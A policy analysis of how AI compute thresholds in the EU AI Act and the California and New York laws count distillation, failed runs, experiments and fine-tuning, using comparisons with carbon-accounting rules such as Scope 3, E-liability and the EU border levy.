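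Lawyers have read the guidelines in different ways. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) advises that distilled versions "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". The annex's exemption for teachers supports the opposite reading. The advice makes more sense for a student that counts as the same model as its teacher under section 2.2.

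The exemption applies even when the parent and the student are the same model, as when a developer uses an early version of a model to teach a later one. It probably only stops the developer from counting the early version's training a second time as the teacher's compute, because compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts. Read literally, though, the exemption would let the developer subtract that training entirely.

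An unreleased teacher model may still be subject to obligations under the AI Act. A recital to the Act exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties by themselves, so this is weaker than an explicit rule for teachers.

### New York's distillation rule and its removal

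New York's legislature took a different approach in June 2025, classifying a distilled model partly by its teacher's compute without adding that compute to the student's total. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model was a "frontier model" if its developer made it by distilling a model above 10^26 FLOP and the student's final training run cost more than $5 million.

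The $5 million minimum excluded small student models. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $5 million buys nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Maverick's training would have fallen slightly below that, so the rule might have missed it even if its teacher had been large enough.

The definition had other gaps. The teacher had to qualify through its own compute, so a student of a distilled model was not covered. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so someone would have had to test its capabilities. The law's duties also applied only to developers whose total spending reached $100 million, so a company that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have trained a frontier model without having to meet them.

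The 2026 amendments removed what Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the "knowledge distillation prong", apparently for consistency with California. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quote, Governor Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the whole bill, so her complaint is weak evidence that lawmakers considered and rejected inheritance.

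The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts "material modifications" to an earlier foundation model, so all of the teacher's compute should count toward a student made by deleting some of the teacher's parameters. Probably none of it counts toward a student trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs, even if the two students behave identically.

The developer of a large teacher remains covered, because the law applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, even if they never release it. A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a frontier model, so a developer that releases only small students need not publish one for them.

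### What life-cycle assessment would do with ten students

ISO 14044 lets accountants avoid allocation by splitting a process into parts that each serve one product, or by system expansion, which widens the study to cover all the products together. In a common variant of system expansion, the accountant subtracts the emissions of whatever the other products replace. If a dairy farm emits 1,000 tonnes and its meat replaces beef that would have caused 300 tonnes, the accountant assigns the remaining 700 tonnes to the milk.

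Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and then makes ten students, each of which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training and labels. Splitting the process works for the compute used by each student alone, but not for the teacher's training, because it served all ten.

| How the teacher's training is assigned | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
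| All of it to each student | 2.04 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth to each | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| By revenue: a student earning 60% | 1.24 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| By revenue: each of the other nine | 1.29 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| None | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |

If the teacher's compute is divided among its students, a developer can lower every student's total by making more students. With two students, each is assigned half the teacher's compute and totals 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding a third, even a useless one, brings each total down to 7.1 × 10^25, below California's threshold, although the first two students have not changed. If the compute is divided by revenue, there is also no way to know the shares before release, and a price cut could change a model's legal status.

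Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students by the number of tokens each received from the teacher would be like dividing a dairy farm's emissions between milk and meat by mass. ISO 14044 calls for a stricter physical basis that reflects how the burden changes with the quantity of each product. The teacher's training compute doesn't change when the developer adds a student, so no such relationship exists.

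System expansion gives a more sensible result if the regulator treats the teacher and its students as one family. The family's total is 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which the developer reports once. Casper and colleagues mention regulating "model families" as an option but leave the details to others. The subtraction variant fails badly. If each of the other nine students replaces a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train without a teacher, the remaining student's total is 2.4 × 10^26 minus 3.6 × 10^26, or −1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

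### The rival rules for recycled material

Recycling raises a similar problem, because one batch of metal serves several products in turn. Suppose making a tonne of new aluminium causes 10 tonnes of emissions and melting it down for reuse causes 1. A factory makes window frames from the new metal, and another firm later turns the frames into engine parts, which end up in landfill. The total is 11 tonnes, and accountants have at least three ways to assign it:

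| Rule | Window frames | Engine parts |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled content (also called cut-off) | 10 | 1 |
| End-of-life credit | 1 | 10 |
| Equal split | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The recycled-content rule rewards firms that buy scrap. The end-of-life rule rewards firms that make recyclable products, and assigns the emissions from producing the new metal to its last user. Industries have argued over these rules for decades, partly because each favours different materials. Aluminium producers have tended to support end-of-life credits because demand for scrap already exceeds supply, so rewarding firms for buying it would mostly move scrap between buyers.

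The Commission's treatment of distillation closely matches the recycled-content rule. When aluminium window frames are recycled into engine parts, that rule assigns the emissions from remelting to the engine parts and the emissions from making the original aluminium to the window frames. Similarly, the compute used to generate private data counts towards the student model, while the compute used to train the teacher counts only towards the teacher. This works for aluminium because someone accounts for the window frames' emissions. It works less well for distillation when the teacher never reaches the market and the law assesses only released models, because the teacher's training compute is then left out.

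The end-of-life rule would move the teacher's whole burden to the students, which seems reasonable when a developer trains a teacher only to make them. But it would leave almost no compute attributed to the teacher. Any of these rules can balance an emissions account, but two of them would give a misleadingly low compute figure for a very capable teacher.

### Double counting and the E-liability proposal

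Critics of Scope 3 have proposed replacing it with a system that records each tonne of emissions in only one account at a time. Accounting professors Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna set out the best-known version in *Accounting for Climate Change* (2021). They object to Scope 3's double counting and to companies' use of industry averages to fill gaps in their data, because a firm that finds a cleaner supplier may then see no change in its figures.

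Their alternative, E-liability, treats emissions like the cost of goods in ordinary bookkeeping. A farm that emits 1,000 tonnes passes that liability to the dairy along with the milk. The dairy adds 100 tonnes and passes 1,100 to the supermarket. Under Scopes 1 and 3, the farm's 1,000 tonnes would appear in all three companies' inventories, whereas E-liability removes them from the farm's books when the milk goes to the dairy.

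E-liability gives up an overlap that Scope 3 allows on purpose, and it also leaves out emissions from later in the supply chain. A carmaker would account for the emissions from making the steel in its cars but not for those from the petrol that drivers burn, which are usually larger.

Carbon accounting's rule that each tonne may be counted only once does harm when applied to a compute trigger. Unlike carbon, which accountants can move from one ledger to another, capability stays with the teacher after it trains a student. If a teacher passed its 2 × 10^26 FLOP to ten students, it would be left with none, although it could still do everything it did before. Each student would carry a tenth, and that share would shrink with every new student.

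Double counting is harmless in a trigger that nobody sums, but other objections to giving each student the full burden survive:

- **The same run can enter one model's total twice.** Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the company's R1 model, and object that its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1. But DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's own base model. Adding R1's full compute to V3's would count that base twice. A developer should list every run in a model's ancestry and count each one once.
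- **Duties can multiply even when the compute doesn't.** Ten near-identical students could mean ten sets of tests and reports. Reporting by family would remove most of this cost.
- **The total may overstate what a weak student can do.** A small model that learned a little from a very large teacher would have almost the same count as the teacher.

The size of the overstatement depends on the student. A full count gives DistilBERT 103% of BERT's compute, while a count without the teacher gives 3%. DistilBERT's performance was 97% of BERT's, so the full count is a much better guide. But if a student needs 60% less compute than an ordinary model, the saving Pistillo and Villalobos report for the best distilled models, then a student trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 10^25, far less than a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26. One old model and one comparison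 aren't conclusive, but they suggest that full inheritance suits students close to their teacher's size and gives too high a figure for much smaller ones. New York's original approach, which set a minimum size for the student, handled this better than any of the divisions above.

### The border levy's rule for precursors

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a levy on imports such as steel, aluminium and cement, entered its charging phase in January 2026. It makes some materials carry their emissions into the goods made from them. The rules call such materials precursors, and calculate the emissions per tonne of a finished good as:

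(emissions from making the good + precursor emissions) ÷ tonnes of the good

Suppose a factory makes one tonne of screws from 1.1 tonnes of steel wire. Making each tonne of wire caused 2 tonnes of emissions, and making the screws adds 0.3 tonnes. The emissions counted for the screws are 1.1 × 2 + 0.3, or 2.5 tonnes, whether the factory made the wire or bought it. Without the precursor term, which covers the wire's emissions, the count would be only 0.3 tonnes, and a manufacturer could avoid most of the levy by importing screws instead of wire.

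A similar rule for compute would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, whoever owned the teacher. The levy can divide a steelworks' emissions by weight because the 1.1 tonnes of wire in one batch of screws can't go into another batch. But a developer can use the same teacher's outputs to train any number of students, so the rule would have to count all of the teacher's training compute for each student or return to dividing it among them, which rewards making more students.

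The levy also covers only listed precursors, and a compute rule would need a similar limit. The public web contains a lot of chatbot text, so almost any new language model has trained on some output of a larger one. If any amount counted, almost every new model would inherit the compute of the largest teachers. A workable rule might apply only when the developer deliberately used a teacher and the teacher's outputs made up more than a set share of the training data. That share would be partly arbitrary, and there is little evidence for choosing one.

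### Teachers that belong to another company

Many developers use a teacher model through a paid service and never learn how much compute went into it. Casper and colleagues would let them estimate the compute from context and market prices. They also recommend a separate threshold for spending, because a developer that buys queries has an invoice even if it doesn't know the FLOP count.

A dispute from 2026 suggests that neither figure would reveal much. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on evidence such as internet addresses and request data. These numbers are one side's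 account. OpenAI had made a similar allegation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee earlier that month.

By a rough calculation, such a campaign needs little compute. Suppose each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, and the teacher had 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Producing all 16 million answers would take 2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^11), or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 2% of the EU's threshold and about 1/500 of Nesov's estimate for training the teacher. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $2.4 million.

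The Commission's method would add that 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to the students' totals and leave out the teacher's training. This would almost never change a model's classification. A precursor rule would add the teacher's training whether or not the developer had permission to use the teacher, just as the emissions from making steel would still count if the steel were stolen.

For authorised customers, the useful idea in E-liability is that a supplier passes on a verified figure with each sale. A company selling access to a model could state whether the model's compute exceeded a threshold, without revealing the exact amount. The customer could then report that it had used a teacher above the threshold. The service's terms would also have to allow customers to train on the model's outputs, and leading developers generally forbid this for competing models.

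That prohibition makes self-reporting unreliable. A developer that used a competitor's model without permission would have to admit a breach of contract in order to report its compute correctly. The teacher's owner may have logs of the exchanges, but it can't see which ones the developer used for training.

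## Failed runs and experiments

Failed runs and experiments often leave nothing in the released model, although its developer may learn from them how to build it. A teacher model's outputs, by contrast, become part of the student's training data.

Long training runs sometimes crash, so developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Suppose a chip fails at step 60,000 and the last checkpoint was saved at step 50,000. The developer reloads the checkpoint and repeats 10,000 steps. Every rule counts the first 50,000 steps, because their results are in the final model, but the rules differ on whether to count the 10,000 steps lost in the crash.

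When a developer abandons a run, it discards the model and starts from scratch, perhaps with a different design. Small-scale experiments are never meant to produce a product. For example, a developer might train two small models to compare two mixtures of data, then delete both.

| Compute | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Whole-project count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
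| Steps before the checkpoint | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Steps lost in a crash | Probably left out | Left out | Probably left out | Counted |
| Abandoned run | Left out | Left out | Probably left out | Counted |
| Small-scale experiment | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted |

The lost steps seem to fit the Forum's definition of a discarded branch. The Commission counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and lost steps and abandoned runs normally don't contribute. California's wording covers the original run but leaves unclear whether lost steps are part of it. If a model needs 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and crashes waste another 3%, it exceeds 10^26 only if the lost steps count.

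Casper and colleagues object that excluding discarded branches lets a developer leave out a substantial part of its work. But they treat basic research as a grey area, because a company's research is never completely separate from its products.

### Final runs at three AI companies

The best evidence on the size of these omissions comes from company spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on all research and development (R&D) compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Epoch AI published the study in a newsletter that presents its authors' views rather than the organisation's.

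For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $5 billion in R&D compute for 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of those companies' final runs from the models' training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

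Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20%, but their appendix gives 1–10%. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result varied. They matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for research before they release its results.

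| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is probably too low, because MiniMax's R&D total still includes the research for Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies, so its true share could be lower than 12.3% if it also did much research on its own chips.

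The remaining 77–90% of spending paid for failed runs and experiments, but also for synthetic data, which the Commission counts if it is private, and for models that the companies never released. The three totals are therefore upper limits on what failed runs and experiments cost.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. A company pays for a rented chip whether it is in use or idle, and Denain and Wu explain that research involves more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a final run at 30% utilisation and $90 million on research at 15%. The research costs nine times as much but uses 4.5 times as many FLOP, so the final run accounts for 10% of the spending and about 18% of the FLOP.

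Even so, MiniMax's $141 million would buy about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges (25% utilisation and $2.25 per hour). If research ran at half the utilisation of final training, the total would be about 3.4 × 10^25. A whole-project count could therefore put a MiniMax model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not above California's threshold of 10^26, even if a regulator assigned it all the company's R&D compute for the year.

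### The $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 became known as a leading model that cost only about $6 million. The figure comes from the model's technical report, which lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, for a total of $5.576 million (DeepSeek, 2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

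DeepSeek stated that the $6 million covered only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters. The $6 million was therefore not an estimate of the total cost of developing the model, and DeepSeek gave no figure for the rest.

DeepSeek's list of exclusions doesn't mention the training of its R1 teacher model, an omission that Casper and colleagues criticise. But crashes seem to have added little compute, because DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during training.

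V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting the whole project would put V3 over the threshold if the excluded work took more than about twice as much compute as the final run. The three companies that Denain and Wu studied spent 3.4 to 9.4 times as much outside final runs as on them, although the ratio in FLOP was probably lower.

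### The same dispute over AI's carbon footprint

Researchers who measure AI's emissions have faced this boundary question since at least 2019. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that training one translation model caused 192 pounds of carbon dioxide emissions. The estimate rose to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, when it included architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of designs to find a better one.

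They also examined the logs of one of their earlier projects, a model that analyses sentence structure. Training it once took 120 hours on one chip. Developing it took 239,942 chip-hours over 172 days, spread across 4,789 jobs, including some that crashed within minutes. Development therefore used about 2,000 times as much chip time as a single training run.

Patterson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the architecture search estimate was much too high. They included the Google researchers who had run the search, so they knew how it worked. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search tested full-size models, but it had used a smaller model, which cut the computation in each step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of data, which cut it by another factor of 8. Correcting this lowered the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Accounting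 for Google's more efficient chips and data centre lowered it to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original figure.

Patterson and colleagues also objected to press reports that counted the search toward the emissions from training a single model. They compared the search to a supercomputer simulation used to design an efficient light bulb, which nobody would add in full to the footprint of every bulb. Reusing the design from the search in Google's chatbot Meena saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search produced.

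The correction of the estimate is convincing, but the light bulb comparison has limits. A factory might make millions of bulbs from one design, so each bulb's share of the simulation is almost nothing. If an AI developer's experiments contribute to only four models, each model's share could still be large.

Later studies used developers' own records, which avoided much of the guesswork. BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, released in 2022 by an international research collaboration. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated that its final training emitted 24.7 tonnes from the electricity used directly in computation, or 50.5 tonnes including equipment manufacture and other energy use. The developers estimated in *BLOOM* (2022) that final training caused about 37% of the project's computing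 emissions, and that work such as intermediate runs and evaluation caused the other 63%.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) measured emissions from creating a series of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs caused 159 tonnes of emissions and the final runs caused 312 tonnes, so development caused about a third of the combined total.

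The share was much higher for a newer family of models, Olmo 3, whose development included more stages of post-training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted hyperparameter searches (tests of different training settings), ablations and failed runs as development:

| Stage | Total GPU hours | Share used for development |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
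| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

The 2026 paper compares this 82.2% with "about 50%" in the earlier study, but that 50% was the ratio of development to final training, not development's share of the total. Measured in GPU hours, as in the table, development made up about 41% of the earlier total, so the increase was larger than the paper suggests.

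These hours don't directly measure FLOP either, because an idle chip adds hours without doing any arithmetic. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, for example, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for the model's next attempts. Utilisation is lower in research than in final training, so the gap between development and final training would be smaller in FLOP than in hours. The 2026 paper argues the opposite, that lower utilisation would make the gap larger.

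### Many small omissions and a few large ones

Cut-off rules in life-cycle assessment can cause truncation error, the amount missing from a total because the assessment stops too soon. A study of a carton of milk might include the dairy's electricity but not the steel in the power station, or the coal used to make that steel. Each omission is small, but a product has thousands of indirect suppliers, so the omissions can add up. Lenzen (2000) estimated that the error varies by product and can be around 50%.

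Cut-off rules cause only part of this error. Ward, Minx and colleagues also point to missing data, which a stricter cut-off can't fix, and note that the size of the error is still disputed. Lenzen filled the gaps with input-output analysis, which uses economy-wide tables of what each industry buys from the others. These tables average many different products together, which introduces another error. Researchers have argued over which error is larger. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, a reply to a 2017 critique, found that truncation was the bigger problem in a realistic model of the economy.

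The 813 development runs in the 2025 study show how the same error could arise in AI. On average, each emitted about 0.06% as much carbon dioxide as all the final runs combined. A rule that ignored any run below 1% would probably exclude most of them, even though together they emitted 51% as much as the final runs. The Joint Research Centre's 20% limit on the sum of omitted items avoids this problem. To see how much was missing, a developer could also compare the total hours its chips ran with the hours on its list of runs, much as input-output analysis starts from the whole economy.

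Omitting a few large categories can lower a reported total as much as omitting many small items. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaassen and Stoll, 2021) examined 56 large technology companies that had reported 360 million tonnes of emissions. Applying the same boundaries to every company raised the total to 751 million. Of the missing 391 million tonnes, 202 million came from earlier in the companies' supply chains and 189 million from later stages, such as customers' use of products. Most of the gap came from a few scope 3 categories that companies had left out or covered only partly.

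Excluding all experiments from a compute count is more like leaving out a whole scope 3 category than applying a cut-off rule. It's a deliberate choice about the boundary, so nobody can defend it by arguing that the omitted amount is small.

### Whether experiments belong in a model's count

A better defence is that experiments serve many models, often at other companies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identified 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 techniques listed for V3. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that most language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and there is no sensible way to divide that compute among all the models that have benefited.

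However, Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in published papers. They leave out failed attempts and many of the large tests developers run before trusting a new technique, so they can't show that research uses little compute.

Counting experiments could also make the total a worse guide to capability. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn what works from them and skip much of the experimentation. If it then builds an equally capable model, its whole-project count would be lower than that of the company that did the research. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

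The strongest argument for counting experiments is that they use a lot of compute and that developers could easily relabel training as experiments. A developer could call the first 4 × 10^25 FLOP of a training run a "scaling experiment", save a checkpoint and continue from it under another name. It could also declare a run abandoned after using the model to write private training data.

A rule can prevent both tricks by ignoring how the developer labels the work. If the released model inherits parameters from a run, the compute used to produce those parameters counts. If it is trained on private data generated by an abandoned model, at least the compute used to generate that data counts, as it does under the Commission's guidelines. Steps lost in a crash, abandoned runs that contributed nothing to the released model, and small experiments would stay out of the model's total, though a company-wide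 spending test could still cover them.

This boundary may become harder to apply as AI systems take over more of the research. The Commission excludes exploratory work because it helps only through lessons learnt by humans. Morrison, Smith and Strubell expect that systems that use language models to improve training methods will increase the resources used in experiments. If such a system reads the results and chooses the next design, no person has to learn the lessons. And if a developer trains its next model on the records of those experiments, the compute that produced them would resemble the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the Commission already counts.

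## Fine-tuning and repeated modification

When a developer trains an existing model further, the compute used to train the original still contributes to the result, unlike the compute used in most failed runs. Another company may have done that earlier training. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, whether its compute total includes the original model's compute, and which company has duties for it.

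### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't define when it does. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute to indicate such a change:

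1. The modifier finds or estimates the original model's training compute and divides it by three.
2. If it can't do that, it uses a fallback figure. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if not.
3. If the modification used more compute than that figure, the modifier is normally a provider.

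The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The allowance therefore grows with the original model's training compute. An outside company could add 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than California's threshold, to a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider.

The fallback is much stricter for large models. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^25 FLOP, but one that doesn't can use only a third as much. Original developers could therefore spare their customers some duties by publishing how much compute they used.

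If a modified model doesn't pose systemic risk, its provider has to document only the changes, and the provider's copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the added data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The original developer keeps its own duties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

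The rule applies only to outside companies. The Commission's draft would have let a developer's own modifications create a new model, but in the final version they never do, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, considering who controls the model's parameters.

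A modified model may also cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. If an outside company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25, because the Commission counts the compute behind reused parameters. But the modification used only 31% of the original compute, which is below the one-third indicator for a significant change, so the company would not normally be a provider. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since one-third is only an indicator.

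### California's two approaches

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, rather than comparing the two amounts. It sets no minimum size for the modifications it counts, so even a small one can take a model over the 10^26 threshold.

That total determines whether a model is a "frontier model", but the duties apply to a "frontier developer". The law defines the latter as a person who trains such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Read literally, this excludes a company that adds a little compute to someone else's model. But a court might treat the company as having used the whole total, because the definition refers back to the rule that counts the original training run.

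Frontier developers must also publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers have to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so they largely set that test themselves.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. With less compute, the result could be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to test whether derivatives of its model might cause serious harm.

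The bill's definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This seems to have left a gap, since the definition, read literally, omitted most cheap fine-tuning.

### One model modified three times

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and three unrelated firms modify it in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold is one-third of the original training compute, or 10^25 FLOP, so each firm stays below it. Together they add 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the original, for a total of 5.7 × 10^25.

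| Rule | Three firms, one round each | One outside firm does all three | Original developer does all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | No modifier becomes a provider | The firm becomes a provider in round two, if the rounds are added together | Still the same model, with the same duties |
| EU, original compute unknown | All three become providers | The firm becomes a provider in round one | Does not apply |
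| California SB 53 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^26 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original model not covered | Original model not covered | Below 10^26 |

The guidelines don't specify whether several rounds by one firm count as one modification. Adding them together makes more sense, because otherwise a firm could avoid the rule by saving the model and starting a "new" modification. Estimation error could also change the result, because the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin. An original reported at 3 × 10^25 FLOP might have taken only 2.1 × 10^25. The threshold would then be 7 × 10^24, and all three firms would exceed it.

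The California results depend on how much compute the example assumes. If every figure doubles, the third modification brings the total to 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP and creates a frontier model under SB 53. The original developer would clearly be covered if it did all the work. But if three firms made the changes, or one outside firm made all of them, no single company would have used 10^26 FLOP, so on the literal reading none would be a frontier developer even though the model is a frontier model.

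SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would have applied only to a larger original model. If three firms each used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, none would reach the threshold of 3 × 10^25. If one firm did all three rounds, it would use 6 × 10^25 FLOP and create a new covered model, again assuming that the rounds were added together.

### A modification larger than its original

The European Commission expected few modifiers to exceed one-third of the original model's compute at first, and its FAQ describes such cases as exceptional. Composer 2, which the coding software company Cursor released in March 2026, is a clear example. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote that about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base, as *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026) reports.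 Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the one-third threshold.

Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, the base model took roughly 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the finished Composer 2 about 2.3 × 10^25. That would put the base model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the modified model well above it. Cursor might argue that a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose, since the Commission exempts models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

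Cursor initially didn't disclose which model it had started from. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". A rule that adds up compute across several companies would depend on each company disclosing which model it started from.

Two months later, Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (Cursor, *Introducing Composer 2.5*). The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of Composer 2.5's total compute at 85%. Because both models start from the same checkpoint, the compute used to modify one shouldn't automatically count toward the other. A model's running total should include the compute used to make it and its ancestors, not everything a company has done with the same base.

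### How much a small modification can add

A modification that uses far less than one-third of the original model's compute can still change the model substantially. Erben and colleagues describe large gains in mathematics that took about 2% of the original compute for one small model and a fifth for DeepSeek's R1. An outside company could have made either change without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

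Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning at 15%, less than half the Commission's share. The scaling law they use measures only general improvement. Under that law, each of the three firms' modifications alone would reduce the original model's prediction error by about 4%, and all three together would reduce it by about 9%.

Gains can also continue over several rounds. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned first from ordinary mathematics problems and then from problems made by combining them. The second round raised its score on a mathematics competition by 9.7 percentage points and on a broad knowledge test by 5.2. A third round, with more complex combinations, added another 2 points overall.

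One modification may make the next more effective. Cursor gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of additional pre-training, then put them all through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. If two companies did these stages separately, assessing each modification on its own could miss much of their combined effect.

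Removing safeguards can take even less compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives this as a drawback of compute thresholds for modifiers, and warns that a company could stop fine-tuning just below the threshold.

### Judging the change by behaviour

A study for the Joint Research Centre proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would test the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences:

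distance = |change in ability 1| + … + |change in ability 4|

If the distance exceeded a set limit, the modified model could count as new. Suppose the limit is 1 and each of three firms raises the model's reasoning score by 0.4. Each version is only 0.4 from the one before it, but the last is 1.2 from the original. The test therefore catches gradual change only if regulators compare each version with the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure partly because changes in the same direction add up. If one firm raises a score and the next lowers it, the changes cancel out.

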